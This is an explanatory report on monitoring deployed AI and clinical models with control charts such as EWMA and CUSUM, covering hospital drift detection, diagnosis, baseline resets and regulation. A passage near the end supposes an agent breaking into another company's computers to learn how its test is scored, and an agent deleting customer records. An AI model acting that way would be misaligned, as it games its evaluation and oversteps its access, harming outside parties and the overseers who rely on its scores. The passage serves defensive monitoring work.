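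Pooling outputs from several hospitals can hide a change at one of them. In *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) altered the predictions of a breast cancer model in a simulation of four sites. They compared batches of outputs with a reference set using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test instead of a control chart. A pooled monitor had a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 93%. Separate monitors, each using its own site's reference data, averaged 86% on both measures, which means a false alarm on about one in seven unaltered batches. Because the researchers changed the outputs directly, the simulation doesn't show whether such monitors can detect a loss of accuracy.

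### When treatment changes the outcome

Confirmed outcomes can also be misleading, because a useful model changes them. Suppose a model predicts complications for 1,000 patients a month and flags 100 of them. Without intervention, 40 of the flagged patients and 42 of the other 900 would have a complication. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have a complication, would be 40%. The model would be wrong about 60 flagged patients and 42 others, an error rate of 10.2%.

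Clinicians then begin to trust the model and treat 80 of the flagged patients, chosen without regard to their actual risk. The treatment halves the complications in this group from 32 to 16. With the 8 complications among the untreated, the PPV falls to 24% and the error rate rises to 11.8%, although the model is as good as before. Feng, Phillips and colleagues write that the more effective the AI is, the faster its performance appears to degrade.

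Leaving out the treated patients creates the opposite error. Among the remaining 920, the model is wrong about 12 flagged patients and 42 others, so the error rate drops to 5.9%. A chart would show an improvement that comes only from the clinicians' trust and could hide a real decline. Clinicians may also treat patients the model wrongly left unflagged, and each complication they prevent makes the model's prediction look correct.

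The blood culture model would face a related problem in routine use. It is meant to discourage unnecessary cultures, and if a doctor skips a culture on its advice, nobody learns whether the result would have been positive. Schinkel and colleagues avoided this by hiding the predictions.

Feng, Phillips and colleagues consider random withholding the best statistical solution. Clinicians don't see the model's predictions for a randomly chosen group of patients, so those predictions can't affect treatment. This raises ethical questions and leaves few outcomes to chart. If a hospital withholds 10 of its 100 monthly flags, the monthly PPV in that group has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. An EWMA chart with λ = 0.1 and an ARL0 of 500 would take roughly 20 months to detect a fall in PPV from 40% to 30%.

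The hospital can also weight each untreated patient by the inverse of the chance of staying untreated. In the example, each of the 20 untreated flagged patients counts five times, which restores the 100 patients and 40 complications. But the hospital has to know these chances, and they change as clinicians' trust changes. If only 5% of flagged patients stay untreated, each counts 20 times and the chart becomes very noisy.

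Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, propose a method that doesn't need the weights. It follows only untreated patients and tests whether outcomes have changed among those with the same predicted risk. In the example, 8 of the 20 untreated flagged patients have a complication, which is still 40% however many of the others receive treatment. The method charts the relation between predicted risk and outcome with a CUSUM of scores, similar to the score vectors described earlier, and adjusts its limits as the mix of untreated patients changes.

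The comparison is valid under either of two assumptions. The first is that treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk and other recorded characteristics would have had the same outcomes without treatment. The second is that if clinicians use information outside the records to choose sicker patients for treatment, the resulting bias stays constant. For example, if they always leave the healthier flagged patients untreated, the complication rate among untreated flagged patients might be 25% instead of 40%, and 25% becomes the baseline. But if clinicians get better at choosing whom to treat, the rate falls further and the chart can signal even though the model hasn't changed.

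Heavy trust in the model also slows this method, because few high-risk patients remain untreated. The researchers tested the chart on past surgical records, using it to monitor a calculator for the risk of nausea and vomiting after an operation. The chart signalled during the COVID-19 pandemic for a version of the calculator that was not updated, while a continually retrained version remained well calibrated. The timing suggests that the pandemic caused the signal but doesn't confirm it.

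*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines how the choice of criterion affects monitoring. Its example is a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days, where the treatment is an early follow-up appointment. The simulations compare three criteria, each with ordinary records and with data from patients randomly assigned to treatment.

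The first criterion requires the average predictive values to stay above set levels. It is easy to interpret, but it can miss a decline in one group of patients. The second applies the same requirement to each group specified in advance, so it needs more data and a correction for multiple tests. The third requires that predicted risks not be too extreme for any kind of patient. It is the most sensitive, but an alarm may concern a very small group or a flaw that the model had from the start.

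### Simulation, replay and live monitoring

Only one of these eight studies used an EWMA chart, and only one followed a model's predictions on live patients.

| Study | Kind of evidence | Method | Cause of signals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feng, Phillips and colleagues | Simulation | CUSUM | Planted by the researchers |
| Zamzmi and colleagues | Simulation with real images | CUSUM and Shewhart | Planted, apart from the false alarms |
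| Rafael-Palou and colleagues | Simulation with real model outputs | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Planted, apart from the false alarms |
| Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues | Simulation | Six sequential procedures | Planted by the researchers |
| Feng, Gossmann and colleagues | Simulation and replay of past records | CUSUM of scores | Suggested by timing in the replay |
| Lim and colleagues | Replay of past records | EWMA | Matched to events afterwards |
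| Luis and colleagues | Replay of stored X-rays | Adjusted CUSUM | Not checked |
| Schinkel and colleagues | Live predictions, hidden from doctors | Individuals and moving range | No performance signal; admissions explained but not tested |

The simulations show that control charts can detect the kinds of changes that researchers introduced. None of the studies reports a hospital using a chart to find a confirmed fault in a model that its clinicians were using. The direct clinical evidence for EWMA comes from one test, which ran a chart on recorded errors from a model that forecasts attendance. The chart's false-alarm rate is unknown.

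## What to do when the chart signals

In the simulated series of 16 days, the assistant's chart signalled on the sixth day after its pass rate fell from 90% to about 88.5%. A signal means the pass rate has probably changed, but it doesn't identify the cause or show whether the change matters to customers. When real declines are rare, most signals are false alarms, so the first steps should take little effort and be easy to undo.

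### The order of checks

The team should check the measurement first, because a fault there makes every later check unreliable. Someone may have changed the grading instructions, the judge model may have a new version, or the logging software may be losing data. If a time-out cuts off six transcripts a day and they count as failures, the pass rate falls by 1.5 points even though the assistant hasn't changed. The team can look for missing records, rescore the judge's anchor items, and have the current graders regrade a random sample of old answers without seeing the old grades.

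The mix of questions comes next. Suppose 80% of questions are routine, with a pass rate of 92%, and 20% are about customs duties, with a pass rate of 82%. The overall rate is 90%. If the share of customs questions rises to 35%, the overall rate falls to 88.5%, even though the assistant handles each kind of question as well as before. The team can split any change in the overall rate into two parts:

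change = Σ (w′_g − w_g)p_g + Σ w′_g(p′_g − p_g)

Here w_g and p_g are the old share and pass rate of group g, and w′_g and p′_g are the new ones. The first sum is the effect of the change in mix, and the second is the effect of changes in pass rates within groups. In the example, the first sum is −1.5 points and the second is zero. If the shares had stayed the same and the pass rate on customs questions had fallen to 74.5%, the first sum would be zero and the second −1.5 points.

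A team that searches many groups for the source of the signal will often find one that looks bad only by chance. With 20 groups and no real change, the probability that at least one is more than two standard errors below its usual rate is about 37%. A group that looks bad needs to be checked on a fresh sample before the team acts on the result.

If the mix is unchanged, the team should examine the model, its instructions, its documents and its supplier. The most direct test is to run the old and new versions on the same stored questions. If, for example, 92 of 1,600 questions pass only with the old version and 68 pass only with the new one, the net loss is 24 questions, or 1.5 percentage points. The standard error is about √(92 + 68) = 12.6 questions, so the loss is nearly two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The questions must be a random sample. If the team retested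 only questions that had passed before, some would fail by chance, and even an unchanged model would seem to have declined.

The last check is whether users have changed how they use the assistant. They may have started to ask longer questions or to trust it with harder ones. Participants in workshops held by NIST, the US standards agency, asked how to document such changes in behaviour. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists limited understanding of how people interact with AI systems as a gap in current monitoring.

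When a drop in performance has no obvious cause, Feng and colleagues recommend a cause-and-effect diagram, which hospitals already use in quality improvement. The drop goes at the head of the diagram, and the possible causes go on branches grouped by type. For a predictive model, the main types are changes in how common the outcome is, in the inputs, and in the relation between inputs and outcome. Inputs that the model relies on heavily deserve the most attention. Feng and colleagues also advise staff to follow hospital announcements so that they know about a new treatment policy before it affects the chart.

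Finding the cause of a change is often harder than detecting it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. The most common complaint, which appeared in 31 of them, was that faults are hard to trace to one component, and few of the tools and methods addressed this problem. The researchers recommend giving each request an identifier that follows it through data preparation, model calls, document retrieval and tool use. A team could then compare passing and failing requests at each step.

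### Estimating when the change began

Knowing when the decline started lets the team compare it with its record of releases, supplier updates and policy changes. The quickest way to estimate the start date is to trace the EWMA back to the last time it crossed the centre line. In the simulated series, the EWMA was above the line on day 10, at 0.9018, and below it from day 11 until the signal. The estimated first bad day is therefore day 11, which is correct.

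This method can easily be wrong by several days. If a run of good days has lifted the EWMA to 0.915 when the true rate drops to 0.88, the expected EWMA doesn't fall below the centre line until the third day, so the estimate is two days late. If the EWMA was already below the line by chance, the estimate is too early. The method is less precise with a small λ because the EWMA crosses its centre line less often. When nothing has changed, it crosses about once every 5 days with λ = 0.2 and once every 10 days with λ = 0.05.

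A change-point estimate uses the raw results instead. For each possible first bad day, let S be the total number of failures above the expected 40 a day from then until the signal, and let n be the number of days. If the results are normally distributed with a known baseline, the best estimate is the day that maximises

S² / (2nσ²)

where σ is 6 failures. This quantity is the gain in log-likelihood from assuming that the pass rate changed on that day. The table gives the results for the most plausible days, with each day's likelihood as a share of the highest.

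| Assumed first bad day | Extra failures up to day 16 | Estimated fall (points) | Relative likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 55 | 1.4 | 0.26 |
| 9 | 50 | 1.6 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 44 | 1.6 | 0.18 |
| 11 | 49 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 42 | 2.1 | 0.52 |
| 13 | 39 | 2.4 | 0.76 |

Day 11 is again the best estimate, but day 13 is almost as plausible, and day 7 is possible. The team should therefore review everything that changed during that week. They could reasonably suspect a release on day 12, although in this series the decline had already begun by then.

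The calculation also assumes a sudden change. If the pass rate instead falls by 0.1 points a day from day 1 and the chart signals on day 19, a sudden drop on day 7 fits the expected results best. The team would then look for a cause around day 7, almost a week after the decline began.

### Estimating how large it is

The average of days 11 to 16 gives an estimated fall of 2.0 points, but the true fall was 1.5. Overestimates like this are typical because a chart is more likely to signal after a run of results that are low by chance, and the change-point method then tends to choose the start date that makes the fall look large.

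The EWMA at the time of the signal is also a poor estimate of the fall. The chart signals only when the EWMA is at least 1.48 points below the centre line, so it will overstate a true fall of 0.5 points by a factor of about three or more. It will usually understate a large fall because it hasn't had time to catch up. Two days after a 5-point fall, its expected value is only 1.8 points below the baseline.

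The remedy is to estimate the size of the fall using only results collected after the signal. If the company grades 1,600 conversations a day for the next four days, the new average has a standard error of 0.4 points, which is small enough to distinguish a fall of 1.5 points from a false alarm.

The same bias can make a useless repair look successful. The pass rate averaged 88.0% over the six days before the signal, while the true rate was 88.5%. If the team rewrites the assistant's instructions on day 16 and the change has no effect, the pass rate will probably still rise by about half a point. To judge the repair, the team should compare the old and new instructions on the same questions, or give each version to a random half of customers.

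### Graded responses

The right response depends on how confident the team is that something is wrong, how much harm a delay would cause, and how easily it can reverse the action. If the success rate falls by 1.5 percentage points, a company with 4,000 conversations a day gets 60 extra failures a day, or 420 during a week's investigation. That may be acceptable if the failures are unclear answers, but not if they are refunds to the wrong people.

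Naveed and colleagues found that automated responses mostly consisted of blocking unacceptable outputs or retraining the model. These are usually preset actions that don't depend on a diagnosis. They call for a catalogue that matches each cause and its severity to an action, such as isolating a data source, switching to a fallback model or repairing a data pipeline. For the customer-service company, the responses might look like this:

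| Response | When to use it | Who could order it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grade more conversations | After every signal | The analyst who runs the chart |
| Have people review high-risk answers | When the fall persists in new results, or waiting could harm customers | The manager on duty |
| Return to an earlier version | When that version does better on the same questions | The engineer on call |
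| Retrain the model or rewrite its instructions | When the team knows the cause and has tested the change | The owner of the assistant |
| Suspend the assistant | When serious harm is likely | Anyone on call, with a senior manager deciding when to restart |

Human review can take a lot of staff time. If a tenth of the 4,000 daily conversations are high-risk and each takes three minutes to check, the work takes 20 hours a day. A rollback takes less work but helps only if the newer version caused the problem. It won't fix wrong answers about a new refund policy, for example, because the older version also predates the policy. Retraining can do harm if the team hasn't checked the measurement, because faulty labels may have caused the alarm and the model would then learn from them.

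Before the first signal, the company should decide who may act on one. Participants in NIST's workshops asked who can act when monitoring finds a problem, and said the plan after detecting an anomaly was unclear. In the hospital framework of Feng and colleagues, a quality unit of clinicians, administrators, IT staff, statisticians and the model's developers has a process for revising a model or suspending its use. Such a committee suits decisions about retraining, but it is too slow to stop a dangerous system at night.

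Naveed and colleagues suggest automating the response in stages. The software first recommends an action, later carries it out with human approval, and acts alone only after its choices have proved correct. At every stage, it should record what it did and why, and the team should be able to reverse the action. Afterwards, the team should check whether the problem is gone, how long recovery took, and whether the fix caused trouble elsewhere.

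### Restarting the chart

If the team finds and repairs the fault, it restarts the EWMA at the old baseline of 90%. The assistant should return to that level, and the chart will signal again if it doesn't. A new baseline is appropriate only when the company knows why the level changed and accepts the new level, for example after expanding into a country where the questions are harder.

The new baseline should come from results after the change, excluding those that led to the signal. In the example, averaging days 11 to 16 would put the centre line at 88.0% instead of 88.5%. That error is as large as one standard deviation of the EWMA and would delay detection of the next decline. The team can keep the old chart running while it collects at least 30 days of new results.

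If the team finds no cause and resets the baseline to stop the alarms, it can hide a gradual decline. Suppose the assistant's pass rate drops 1.5 points every three months, and each time the team finds no cause and makes the new level the baseline. The chart takes 10.5 days on average to detect each drop, so it looks abnormal for about 42 days of the year and normal for the rest. Each reset seems reasonable because the pass rate is only slightly below the latest baseline, but by the end of the year it has fallen to 84%, and failures in the graded sample have risen from 40 to 64 a day.

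A reset after a false alarm can also hide a later decline. Suppose the true rate is still 90%, but chance pushes the EWMA below its limit and the team adopts 88.5% as the new baseline. If the assistant later declines to 88.5%, its results will match the centre line. An upper limit would probably have exposed the mistake sooner, because results near 90% would have looked like an improvement.

The company can keep accepted losses from adding up across resets by limiting their total. It keeps the launch baseline on record and logs each reset's date, cause, size and approver. If the limit is 2 points, the team can accept one loss of 1.5 points, but a second loss of that size would bring the total to 3 and need a senior manager's approval. The company also sets a fixed floor on the pass rate to catch losses too gradual to cause a signal.

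Naveed and colleagues warn that a monitor's baselines and thresholds can go out of date as models, data and policies change. They recommend checking new thresholds on a later period of data and against task outcomes or expert judgement, since adjusting a threshold doesn't show that the model is working correctly.

### Severe acts that an average misses

An EWMA chart detects changes in how often something happens. It can't prevent a single severe act, such as an agent deleting a customer's records, and it is unlikely to detect one. If the company grades 400 of its 4,000 daily conversations, the sample has a 90% chance of missing the act. If the sample includes it, the extra failure lowers that day's pass rate by 0.25 percentage points and the EWMA by 0.05 points, a tenth of the EWMA's standard deviation.

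A long record without incidents offers limited reassurance. After a year, the company has graded 146,000 conversations. If none contained a severe act, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/146,000, or 1 in 49,000. At 4,000 conversations a day, that rate would mean one severe act about every 12 days.

An agent can also do serious harm while its scores look good. Suppose an agent taking a cybersecurity test breaks into another company's computers to find out how the test is scored. A chart of average scores would be a poor safeguard against this, because that knowledge may raise the agent's score.

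Preventing this kind of harm requires checking individual actions before they take effect. Software can restrict which networks and files an agent can reach, block forbidden commands and require a person to approve large payments. Naveed and colleagues note that monitoring only an agent's final answer can miss an unsafe action that led to a correct result. The block has to work the first time an agent attempts a forbidden action. An EWMA of blocked actions per task can then show whether agents are attempting them more often.

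### What official texts ask for

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The monitoring must be proportionate to the system's risks, follow a written plan, and let the provider evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, does not specify a statistical method or false-alarm rate.

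Under the amended Article 72, the European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to adopt guidance that includes a template for the monitoring plan. The original wording, in *Chapter IX*, required a binding template by February 2, 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, lists August 2, 2026 as the date when Article 72 began to apply to AI systems covered by certain EU product-safety laws. If that is right, providers of those systems must have a monitoring plan more than a year before the guidance is due.

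NIST's March 2026 report, by Rao and colleagues, describes problems but sets no requirements. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 participants. Participants wanted performance baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a repair. Choosing L for an EWMA chart is one way to set such a threshold, but the report doesn't mention control charts or specify how many false alarms are acceptable. It also leaves open how often to monitor and who should do it.

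The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with the question mainly through research and consultation. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use. This request doesn't oblige manufacturers to use a particular chart or false-alarm rate. Zamzmi and colleagues tested control charts at the FDA as part of a research project, not as a regulatory standard.

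FDA rules also affect how a manufacturer can respond to a signal. In 2022, Feng and colleagues wrote that the agency required algorithms to stay unchanged after approval, which meant manufacturers could not quickly retrain a model to fix a problem. The FDA has since issued guidance that lets manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance. A manufacturer that expects to retrain a model after a signal therefore needs to prepare for the retraining before the device goes on sale.

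### What monitoring teams use now

Little of the work reviewed by Naveed and colleagues uses control charts by name. The most common detection methods in the review's 94 sources were fixed thresholds on a measure, distances between old and new distributions, rules about valid data, and language models acting as judges. Significance tests and trained classifiers were less prominent. The classification has no category for control charts, and an EWMA chart would probably count as threshold detection, so we can't tell from the review how many teams use one.

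The researchers included a monitoring method only if practitioners had developed or used it, or if there was evidence of real-world deployment. This rule suits a review of practice, but it leaves out most of the statistical research on EWMA charts. Tool websites made up 39 of the 94 sources, and these may not mention how the tool calculates an alert.

Setting alert thresholds is a common problem, even among people who don't use control charts. Fifteen sources reported poorly chosen thresholds or poor-quality alerts, and 19 offered ways to address them. Reducing repeated and false alarms remained an open problem, as did finding a principled way to balance sensitivity against false alarms. The run-length tables for EWMA charts were designed for striking this balance, but they require a stable baseline and a reliable estimate of its spread.

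Evidence that current tools work is scarce. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on stored data or in controlled settings, and 9 reported an evaluation in live use. The evidence was weakest for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources were tool websites. Some of these sites reported thousands of customers or billions of monitored outputs, but these figures don't measure how many faults the tools caught or how many alarms were false.
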